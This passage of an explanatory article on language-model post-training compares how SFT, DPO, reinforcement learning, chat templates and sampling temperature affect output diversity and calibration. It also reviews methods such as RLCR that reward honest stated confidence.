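| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. Variety of wording often stayed the same or rose. In Think's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in wording variety may only be due to the base model repeating itself a lot.

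RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence in favour of reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of the RL-Zero models had barely changed from the base model. They got 50 to 61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge rated their stories about as highly as the base model's.

One longer training run with code rewards raised first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, from under 20% to about 66%. The trained model's programs were as varied overall as the base model's, but variety among correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

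### The two-teacher explanation

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its having learned from only two teachers, whose answers were probably much alike. The mathematics of SFT makes this plausible. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y) over the example answers, and that average can be split into two parts:

H(data) + KL(data, π)

The first part is the entropy of the examples, which training can't change. The second is zero when the model's distribution matches that of the examples. So the ideal result of SFT is exactly as varied as its data. If the base model has ten ways of explaining a proof and the examples use two, a perfectly trained model will use only those two.

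A fine-tuning set often has only one answer per prompt, and the loss is then lowest when the model gives that answer every time. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes some of the lost variety to this feature of the loss. A model that has learned from many similar prompts won't necessarily give the same answer every time, but the data and the training method can still combine to narrow its output.

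The best evidence for the two-teacher explanation is easy to miss in the stage table. Instruct's SFT stage didn't start from the base model. It started from the Think model as it was after SFT, which had only 38% of the base model's variety left. The average therefore went like this:

| Point in Instruct's training | Variety of meaning, % of base |
|---|---|
| Base model | 100 |
| After Think's SFT | 38 |
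| After Instruct's own SFT | 62 |
| After DPO | 39 |
| After RL | 34 |

Instruct's own SFT stage therefore increased the model's variety by 24 points. The same training method reduced variety with one set of examples and increased it with another, which is hard to explain without the data. Variety rose on 13 of the 15 tasks. The exceptions were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about the form of its answer, and WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more than Instruct at SFT on every task, but their task-by-task figures show that Instruct lost more on these two.

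The number of teachers may still not be the reason, because Instruct's examples also had different prompts and no reasoning text. Further training on any new material might also make a narrow model's outputs more varied. Nobody trained one model on outputs from two teachers and another on outputs from ten while keeping the prompts the same.

DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the diversity Think lost at SFT could come from narrowing that R1 had already undergone and passed on through its answers. The same uncertainty applies to text-davinci-002.

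### Taking away the reasoning text

Think's answers could also be less varied because the model reasons before it answers. If that reasoning leads to the same conclusion each time, skipping it might restore some variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer.

Having the model answer without reasoning restored almost no variety on most tasks. On GSM8K, variety of meaning was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, while accuracy fell from 93% to 75% without reasoning. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that no task shows a recovery.

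Their results for summaries don't fit that conclusion. The last two columns show how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the model's summary to a reference summary:

| Source of the texts | Variety: base | Variety: Think | Variety: no reasoning | Preferred: Think | Preferred: no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
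| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

When Think was made to answer with an empty reasoning section, its summaries of Reddit posts regained more than four fifths of their lost variety. The summaries also got much worse, so the extra variety may be largely mistakes. Think had never been trained to answer this way, which could explain both changes. The claim that suppressing the reasoning restores no variety holds up well for maths. For summaries, the model can evidently still produce varied text, but not of the same quality.

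### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Suppose a base model answers a maths problem 16 times. Eight answers are wrong in eight different ways, four correctly use algebra and four correctly use a graph. After training, all 16 are right and use algebra. The number of different approaches has dropped from ten to one, but eight of the nine that disappeared were mistakes, so the only real loss is the graph method.

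Karouzos and colleagues separate these effects on tasks with checkable answers. They measure variety once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones. The share of the loss that counts as real narrowing is

(fall in variety among correct answers) / (fall in variety among all answers)

On IFEval, variety among all answers fell by 0.153, from 0.349 in the base model to 0.196 in Think. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.146, from 0.333 to 0.187, so about 95% of the loss was real narrowing rather than the removal of wrong answers. This makes sense for a request such as a poem without commas, since countless poems qualify and the model doesn't need to drop any of them to answer correctly.

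On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the base model made many more mistakes, so removing them accounts for more of the loss. The percentages in the article's text don't match those that follow from its table of results:

| Task | Real narrowing, as stated | Think, from the table | Instruct, from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.4% | 95% | 91% |
| MBPP | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| Three maths tasks | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |

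If 62% of Instruct's loss on MBPP was real narrowing, the other 38% came from removing errors, so the two shares may be reversed in the text. Either way, real narrowing accounts for a larger share of the loss on IFEval than on MBPP. But by the table's figures, it also accounts for most of the loss on MBPP.

The comparison may also cover different problems for each model. Measuring variety among correct answers takes at least two correct answers, so problems that the base model almost never solves are left out of its figure. A trained model solves more of the hard problems, so its figure includes more of them. Unless the comparison uses the same prompts for both models, some of the difference in variety may come from the problems rather than the answers.

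### When is less variety a fault?

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only variety among good answers is worth much. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what to do with it. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. They treated two programs as the same if their outputs matched on every test, however different the code looked.

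By ordinary measures, models trained on preferences often came out less varied than base or SFT models. When only valid programs counted toward variety, they came out more varied across all attempts, but they were still narrower among the valid programs alone. These results can all be true at once. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a base model writes 20 valid programs that all do different things, while a preference-trained model writes 90 valid programs that do 45 different things. The second model's valid programs overlap far more, but a user who wants ideas gets 45 from it instead of 20.

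Lost variety may not matter to a user who samples once and wants a correct answer. It matters more when someone samples many times, as in majority voting, where a program takes the most common final answer from several attempts. Voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve.

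Karouzos and colleagues therefore compare two models that each solve about 49% of a set of algebra problems: the maths version of RL-Zero, and Think without its reasoning. Voting raised RL-Zero's score by 15 points and Think's by 7. The researchers attribute RL-Zero's larger gain to the greater variety of its correct answers. That can't be the direct reason, because voting counts only final answers, so two correct solutions add the same two votes whether or not their methods differ. More likely, RL-Zero's wrong answers were more scattered, so they seldom outvoted the right one.

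The loss of variety seems most harmful for stories and contested questions. On story prompts, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. These results are compatible because the judge read only one story from each model at a time. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, both lineages kept only 22% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures can't show which viewpoints disappeared.

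*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares a model's output with human-written material instead of with a base model's output. Some models wrote only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. Even if each review is well written, together they mislead a reader who wants to know what people thought of the book. The same tendency can help in code, because models more often settle on efficient solutions.

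### Do the data decide the outcome?

Karouzos and colleagues say that data composition determines the narrowing. Later in the article they make a more limited claim, that the data determine when variety disappears but not how much is left at the end. The more limited claim fits the results better, since Think and Instruct finished with similar amounts, 38% and 34%.

The two models might have ended up similar simply because they shared so much training, regardless of how the rest of it differed. Both went through the same SFT stage on the two teachers' answers, drew their DPO prompts from the same pool and finished with the same kind of RL. Testing whether broad data would leave more variety at the end would require starting Instruct from the base model.

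The order of the stages also affects how much blame each one gets. Suppose SFT and DPO would each, on their own, remove the same six of a model's ten styles of answer. Whichever comes first then removes six, and the other removes none. Instruct's results look a lot like this:

| Tasks | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries, CRUXEval, algebra, geometry, TruthfulQA | 8–20% | 42–63% |
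| HumanEval, MBPP, IFEval, Alpaca, stories, PRISM, WildBench | 47–73% | 2–15% |

The same DPO run produced every figure in the last column, and it removed the most diversity where SFT had left the most. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' view that DPO did little to Think because there was little diversity left to remove. It doesn't rule out a contribution from the preference data, because the two models' DPO sets differed and Instruct's included pairs that a GPT model had judged. If its judgments favored a certain style, some of the 23 points that Instruct lost at DPO may come from an evaluator's bias.

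The RL figures are weak evidence about RLHF because all three lineages used verifiable rewards, and none was optimized against a reward model trained on human choices. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty could help preserve variety, as in RL-Zero. But Think and Instruct had no KL penalty in their RL stage either, so its absence can't explain why RL-Zero kept so much more variety.

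There is also a problem with temperature. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. They checked the effect on the base model and found that its variety of meaning was 11% lower at 0.6, which is small next to a loss of 62%. But a low temperature does more to a model that is already narrow. Take two models that choose between two answers:

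| Split between the answers | Chance that two samples differ, temperature 1.0 | Same, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 48% | 45% |
| 90–10 | 18% | 5% |

The narrow model has 38% of the other model's variety at a temperature of 1.0, but only 11% at 0.6. Checking the base model alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the temperature. The losses in the stage table may be larger than those someone sampling at 1.0 would see, although the models could well rank in the same order.

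### Studies that blame another stage

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute the narrowing to DPO. They used 53 story prompts from Reddit and sampled 50 stories per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. Base models often drift off topic or repeat themselves, so each story began with the first 20 tokens of a human-written one. In all five model families, the final model's stories were less varied than the base model's. For two older families from the Olmo project, OLMo and OLMo 2, they also compared the versions in between, and the largest loss of variety came at the DPO stage.

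Olmo 3, by contrast, lost more variety in its stories at SFT than at DPO, with prompts from the same collection. Instruct lost 49% at SFT and 9% at DPO, and Think lost 56% and 6%. The temperature differed, and so did the human openings, which add some variety to every model's stories. Still, the two results together make it doubtful that DPO is always the main cause. DPO may reduce variety most when the SFT data have left a model fairly varied.

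Peeperkorn and colleagues also restored variety without retraining, by using the base model to guide the final model while it writes. This method, conformative decoding, usually made the stories more varied, and their quality stayed the same or improved. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their test with the reasoning text that changes to sampling are not enough on their own. That conclusion is too broad if the developer still has the base model and can use conformative decoding.

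Karouzos and colleagues read *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* as showing that the loss of variety in creative tasks happens at the reward step. Yun and colleagues cite it as evidence that SFT alone reduces variety. The two readings are compatible because the study measures variety at every step, and a smaller loss at SFT can come before a larger one at the reward step.

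Other studies can't separate the stages at all. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The chat model's invented customers had more similar names and backgrounds, and its 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" fell into a few tight clusters. When Mohammadi steered the model away from its usual answer, it returned to that answer, as text-davinci-002 had done for janus. He suggests that RLHF is responsible, but the chat model had also been through SFT, so the comparison shows only their combined effect.

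### Chat templates

Models also learn a format from fine-tuning data. Developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing who is speaking. To test whether the template itself makes answers more alike, Yun and colleagues sent the same models the same request, either inside the full template or as plain text.

In one test, they asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times. The plain request produced headlines about sport, health, politics and other subjects. With the template, nearly all the headlines were about science. Across five models and nine tasks, the plain request gave more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. Here are some of the results for stories that the model had to continue from a short opening (ROCStories):

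| Model | With template | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT only | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The Tulu model had gone through SFT but not DPO or reinforcement learning, so neither of those can explain its template effect.

Yun and colleagues then tested how different parts of the template affected variety. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it, and replies varied most when the model received only the request. With the full template, entropy was lower at the start of the reply, as if the model settled early on a familiar kind of answer because of the markers. The researchers suggest that models come to associate the markers with the answers they saw during fine-tuning.

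Yun and colleagues don't filter the answers generated without a template for quality. Without a template, a chat model may ignore the request or continue writing it instead of answering, and a measure of distance between texts would count that as variety. When they fine-tuned one model with several formats, keeping the same format in training and use helped on GSM8K (math problems) and IFEval (instruction following), but made little difference on tests of general knowledge.

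In Yun and colleagues' comparison, variety changes a good deal with the prompt even though the weights stay the same, which changes how we should read the claim that narrowing is in the weights. Training seems to teach the model to be narrow specifically in chat. Karouzos and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with this, because they emptied the reasoning section rather than removing the template. But since the prompt format affects variety, a study that prompts its base model with plain text and its chat model with a template measures the combined effect of training and format.

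### Mixing pretraining text back in

Developers had used data to limit the side effects of RLHF well before these studies. In 2022, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT reported that RLHF made its models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. OpenAI's remedy was to keep training the model on some pretraining text during the reinforcement learning stage. This added a third term to the objective:

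E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) + γ · E[log π(x)]

Here x is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets how much that text counts. The new term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. It reversed most of the losses and worked better than raising β. The reward model stayed the same, so the improvement didn't depend on better scores.

Later work has made the tax look less specific to RLHF. Yun and colleagues note that similar limitations appear after SFT alone. The size of the tax also depends on the skill. In Karouzos and colleagues' results, Instruct improved greatly at school maths over its full training. But on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a piece of code will output, Instruct's first-attempt accuracy rose from 16% to 33% by the end of DPO and then fell to 18% during RL. This fall happened even though the RL rewards came from an automatic check.

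OpenAI designed the extra term to protect skills, and it may do less to protect variety. It preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text, but Yun and colleagues found that the narrowing is strongest inside the chat template. A model could continue web pages with as much variety as before and still write the same story for every user who asks for one. A researcher could test this by training a chat model with and without the extra term, then sampling both versions on ordinary text and inside the chat template.

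## Why do models lose calibration when the scoring is correct?

OpenAI added a term to InstructGPT's objective, the average of log π(x) over ordinary text, which is the same score that models maximise in pretraining. Besides protecting skills, this score keeps a model's probabilities calibrated, because a model gets the best average by giving each continuation its true probability. A reward for right answers does not have this effect, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake.

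### Two kinds of confidence

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question and gives the token "B" a probability of 85%. That is its token-probability confidence, which the user normally doesn't see. If the model writes "I'm 85% sure it's B", that is its stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that one can be well calibrated while the other is not. Users depend on the stated confidence, while software with access to the token probabilities can use those instead.

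Token probabilities are an awkward measure of confidence for longer answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instead ask each question 50 times and group the answers by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

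### What log loss rewards

Suppose a model meets many two-answer questions that it can't tell apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A. Log loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises, is −log of the probability the model gave to whatever turned out to be right. Its average here is

−0.7·log p − 0.3·log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best average score. The Brier score is also proper. It is the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

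Now reward the model only for being right. If it picks A with probability p, its chance of being right is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which keeps rising until p reaches 1:

| Probability of A | Log loss (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.250 | 66% |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.294 | 69.6% |
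| 100% | infinite | 0.300 | 70% |

The model that earns the most reward answers A every time. Even though every score it received was correct, it then assigns a token probability of 100% to answers that are wrong 30% of the time.

A KL penalty makes the result less extreme, but usually not by much. Suppose the reference model gives answer A its calibrated probability of 70%, and β is 0.1. The average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Dividing the gap of 0.4 by β gives 4, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by e^4, or about 55. This raises A's probability to about 99.2%. With β at 1, it would be about 78%.

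Log loss also has a limit, because it rewards a model for matching its training text even where the text is wrong. If 30% of the texts on some subject repeat a myth, the model gets the lowest loss by giving the myth a probability of 30%. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. However, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's large pretrained models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, as long as the prompt listed the possible answers.

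### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Log loss applies to single tokens, so it isn't obvious that it should also make whole answers calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of a certain simple kind would lower its log loss. For example, if a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% right, lowering the probability of its top answers to 60% would reduce its log loss by about 0.023 nats per question. The researchers then assume that pretraining has already made easy improvements like this one, which is plausible but unproven.

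A model can easily reduce its loss by making some answers less likely only if it can predict, before it writes the first word, how its own answers will be distributed. Otherwise it can't tell which answers to make less likely. This prediction is easy when the question is the capital of France and hard when it requires a long calculation.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia, factual and maths questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. The instruction-tuned versions were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

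The most useful comparison is between the base model Mistral 7B and two fine-tuned versions of it, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT and then DPO. The base model and the SFT version were better calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT minimises log loss and DPO doesn't. But the comparison covers only one base model, and DPO learns from preference judgements, so mistakes in those judgements could have contributed to the miscalibration.

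Reasoning can also spoil calibration, even without reinforcement learning. Base models became underconfident when they worked through maths problems step by step. On the school problems in GSM8K, the most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with a trained model that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of reasoning and training.

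The best-known evidence about a commercial system is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), whose plots show that GPT-4's calibration was worse after post-training than before. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, so the plots can't show whether the decline came from RLHF or SFT, or whether the fault was in the objective or the ratings.

A model can lose some calibration and still give useful probabilities. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. If the paper tested the post-trained GPT-4, the model kept much of its calibration after post-training, at least for confident answers in this field.

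Outsiders can't easily compare the calibration of current systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### What a change of temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but recalculating them at the same temperature, 2.5, removed most of the miscalibration on three separate tests.

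This repair can only work if the model is still more confident in answers that are more likely to be correct. Suppose training raises confidences of 60%, 70% and 90% to 92%, 99.2% and 99.996%. All three are now too high, but they are still in the right order, so a formula can convert them back. If training had raised all three to 99%, the differences between them would be lost, and no formula could recover them.

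The RLHF objective's best solution predicts rescaling. Take three groups of two-answer questions on which the reference model is perfectly calibrated, reward the model for being right, and set β to 0.1. A temperature of about 5.7 exactly repairs the middle group:

| Favourite answer is right | Confidence after training | Confidence at temperature 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 60.4% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
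| 90% | 99.996% | 85.6% |

One temperature gets close for all three groups, though not all the way. The last group would need a temperature of about 4.6. (Anthropic's model needed less correction than this, which is unsurprising, since its rewards and training were different.)

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that calibration shifts by different amounts after RLHF, and proposes a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It reports that this improves calibration by 10 to 50% or more over earlier calibration methods on three benchmarks, while keeping the performance gains from RLHF.

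Correcting calibration with a temperature has two limits. As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains, developers usually fit the temperature to labelled data, so they need questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort a model in ways that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

Restoring calibration also doesn't show why it was lost. A correct reward can stretch the scale, as in the table, but so can a reward model that gives higher scores to the answers the language model already rated most probable. Telling these two causes apart requires an experiment in which the evaluator makes practically no mistakes.

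### Maths with a correct checker

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, using an automatic check of the answer as the reward. The model's average token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

They used three measures of calibration. The first is the expected calibration error, on a scale of 0 to 1. The second, positive calibration error (PCE), counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. The third, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. These are averages over five sets of competition problems:

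| Confidence measured | Accuracy | Calibration error | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated in words, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated in words, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362, which they take as proof that correct rewards make overconfidence worse. But by their own definition, PCE adds up only some of the gaps that make up the calibration error, so it can't exceed that error. After training, they report a PCE of 0.362 and a calibration error of 0.248. Perhaps they averaged PCE over the overconfident bins alone, in which case it could rise even while the number of overconfident answers fell.

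The ordinary calibration error fell because accuracy rose by about 11 points while confidence had little room to rise. A user who trusted the model's token probabilities would have been misled less after training than before.

The measure of confidence is also doubtful. The article's formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. For a 500-token solution with a probability of 98% per token, that gives about 0.004%, so an average above 0.98 presumably comes from averaging over tokens instead. But such an average measures how predictable the wording is, which can be low even when the model is certain that the answer is 77, because it can phrase the solution in many ways.

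Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, avoid this problem by measuring only whether a model's right answers are more predictable to it than its wrong answers to the same question. They call this measure AUC, and it does not require treating the number as a probability of being right. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO, accuracy on the test problems kept rising while AUC kept falling.

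This fall in AUROC is better evidence of damage than the rise in PCE, because rescaling the finished scores cannot correct their order. In Ma and colleagues' results, AUROC for token probabilities fell as well, though only from 0.796 to 0.749. Part of such a fall may come from the questions, because once a model has learned to solve the problems where its mistakes were obvious, its remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

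Wang and colleagues explain the fall by proving that GRPO's update is the same as one designed to widen the gap in predictability between right and wrong answers, with every increase counting equally. Suppose the gaps for two pairs of answers are 0.1 and 2, and an update changes them to −0.1 and 3. The total rises from 2.1 to 2.9, but the wrong answer in the first pair is now more predictable than the right one, so only half of the pairs are in the right order.

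The theorem shows that GRPO does nothing specifically to protect the ranking, but not that the ranking must get worse, so the decline needs a further cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy problems and makes both right and wrong answers more predictable. A KL penalty might also have kept the model closer to its original ranking, but their runs had none.

Ma and colleagues make the stronger theoretical claim that, for an overconfident model, the update direction that improves accuracy always works against calibration. In their proof, they calculate how an update changes confidence but treat accuracy as fixed. In a real update, accuracy also rises, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. This seems to have happened in their own experiment, where the calibration error fell.

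They also tried to repair the trained model with a small classifier that predicted from token statistics whether an answer was right. Its AUROC was only 0.575, and they concluded that RLVR had distorted the model's internal representation. But the trained model's plain token probabilities reached 0.749 on the same problems, so the information was still there and the classifier had failed to capture it.

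When the checker was correct, token probabilities became more extreme and somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they kept most of their usefulness. Stated confidence was much worse.

### "Probably" every time

In the discussion under *Mysteries of mode collapse*, one commenter defended fine-tuned models by arguing that a model that is unsure (80% sure, in the commenter's example) should always say "Probably" instead of varying its answer. Casper and colleagues make the same argument.

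If one answer has an 80% chance of being right and the other 20%, a model that samples in proportion to those chances is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while one that always gives the likelier answer is right 80% of the time. In the commenter's view, fine-tuning turns a model's probabilities from predictions about text into choices about what to write. A 99% probability on the word "Probably" is then not overconfident, because the word itself expresses the doubt. The commenter added that people already lower the temperature of pretrained models to get a similar effect.

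If this is right, poorly calibrated token probabilities are mostly a problem for software that reads them, or for anyone who uses agreement between samples as a sign of reliability. But the argument depends on the model saying "Probably" when it is 80% sure and "Yes" when it is certain. Otherwise, the user loses the information in the probabilities and nothing replaces it.

A checker that scores only the final answer doesn't encourage calibration, because "Yes", "Probably yes" and "Yes, I'm 100% sure" all earn the same reward. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model that gives confident wording higher scores could make calibration even worse.

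The experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that training alone doesn't keep a model's stated confidence informative. Before GRPO, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right answer in about 61% of comparisons between a right and a wrong one. After GRPO, this fell to 53%, hardly better than chance, so the stated confidence lost most of the little information it had carried. Its calibration error improved from 0.435 to 0.372, but only because the model's accuracy rose.

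*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models preferred phrases that express certainty over phrases that express doubt, even at the maximum temperature. A temperature that fixes the probabilities of multiple-choice answers can therefore leave the wording as overconfident as before.

Researchers can also rescale stated confidence after the fact, but this doesn't necessarily make it informative. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) asked two small GPT-5 models how confident they were in their ratings of texts. On one dataset, Humicroedit, GPT-5-mini had these results:

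| | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| Rescaled by temperature | 0.136 | 0.251 |
| Rescaled by a formula that can also shift the figures (Platt scaling) | 0.031 | 0.235 |

Platt scaling removed nearly all of GPT-5-mini's calibration error but left a Brier score close to 0.25, which is what a model would get by always saying "50%". These results look much like those of a model that states the same confidence every time. Correcting such a model would lower its Brier score by 0.329², or about 0.108, and leave 0.229. If GPT-5-mini behaved this way, its stated confidence carried almost no useful information. There is no version of the model from before reinforcement learning to compare it with, so the result doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

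Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite more favourable studies, in which the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. The commenter's argument is a sound account of what a good assistant should do, and some models evidently do part of it. But it gives little reason to assume that a model will express in words the uncertainty missing from its probabilities.

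### Rewarding honest confidence

If the loss comes from rewarding only correctness, adding a proper scoring rule to the reward should help. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, RLCR, has the model state its confidence along with its answer and includes a Brier score in the reward. In its simplest form, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. For the earlier questions, where A is right 70% of the time, the average rewards are:

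| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.49 |
| A | 100% | 0.40 |
| B | 30% | 0.09 |

The model earns the most by giving the more likely answer and stating that answer's actual chance of being right. In general, an answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average when the model states its confidence as p, so the scoring still rewards being right as often as possible.

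With some proper scoring rules, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest one. If log loss replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer labelled "0% confident" would score zero. The Brier score prevents this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

Ma and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B model with RLCR. Compared with ordinary GRPO, RLCR reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139 and raised AUROC from 0.532 to 0.753, averaged over the five maths sets. So the model could learn to state its confidence more accurately, but ordinary training didn't reward it for doing so.

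Researchers presenting a rival method argue that RLCR lowers accuracy. On AIME 2024 it did, with 32.8% right against 40.0% for GRPO, but on the easier MATH-500 RLCR did better, with 90.2% against 88.0%. The average gap was less than one point (56.5% against 57.4%) when both models had to state their confidence, and about four points when only RLCR had to. Because these researchers were promoting their own method, a different team might have got more out of RLCR.

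The rival method, DCPO, rewards the solution tokens for being right and separately rewards the confidence statement tokens for being accurate, so a badly chosen confidence figure doesn't penalize good reasoning. DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128.

DCPO's confidence reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is not a proper scoring rule when the target is a single outcome. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average difference is smallest at a stated confidence of 100%. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by making part of the target the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. If that share and the single outcome have equal weight, the stated confidence that earns the most reward on average is still 85% instead of 70%. The good results suggest that this matters less in practice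 than in theory, perhaps because the model can often tell from its finished solution whether it went wrong.

Wang and colleagues change how much each answer counts in the update and leave stated confidence alone. A pair of right and wrong answers has a large effect when the wrong one is more predictable to the model, and a small effect when the right one is. They report up to 15% better calibration for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy about the same as GRPO's or higher.

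Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, start from a related observation, that a lucky guess and a confident success get exactly the same update. They ask the model to predict whether its answer will succeed, and then give double weight to the answers where it was mistaken about this. On science questions, they measured how often the model failed after predicting success:

| Training | First five steps | Last five steps |
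|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Extra weight on all failures | 73.9% | 25.0% |
| Extra weight on mistaken predictions | 73.2% | 23.9% |

Extra weight on failures worked nearly as well, so most of the improvement on these questions didn't require the model's predictions. The predictions did matter on a second task, using software tools, where the rate ended at 40.7% with ordinary training, 39.3% with extra weight on failures and 33.6% with extra weight on mistaken predictions.

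Ordinary training also cut the failure rate by more than half. A model that always expects to succeed will be right more often as it gets better at the task, even if it has learned nothing about its own limits.

All of these methods need a way to decide whether an answer is right. That is easy for a maths problem but much harder for advice about a rash or a lease, where a developer has to rely instead on human judgements of how much doubt a reply should express.

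## Where do hedging and needless refusals come from?

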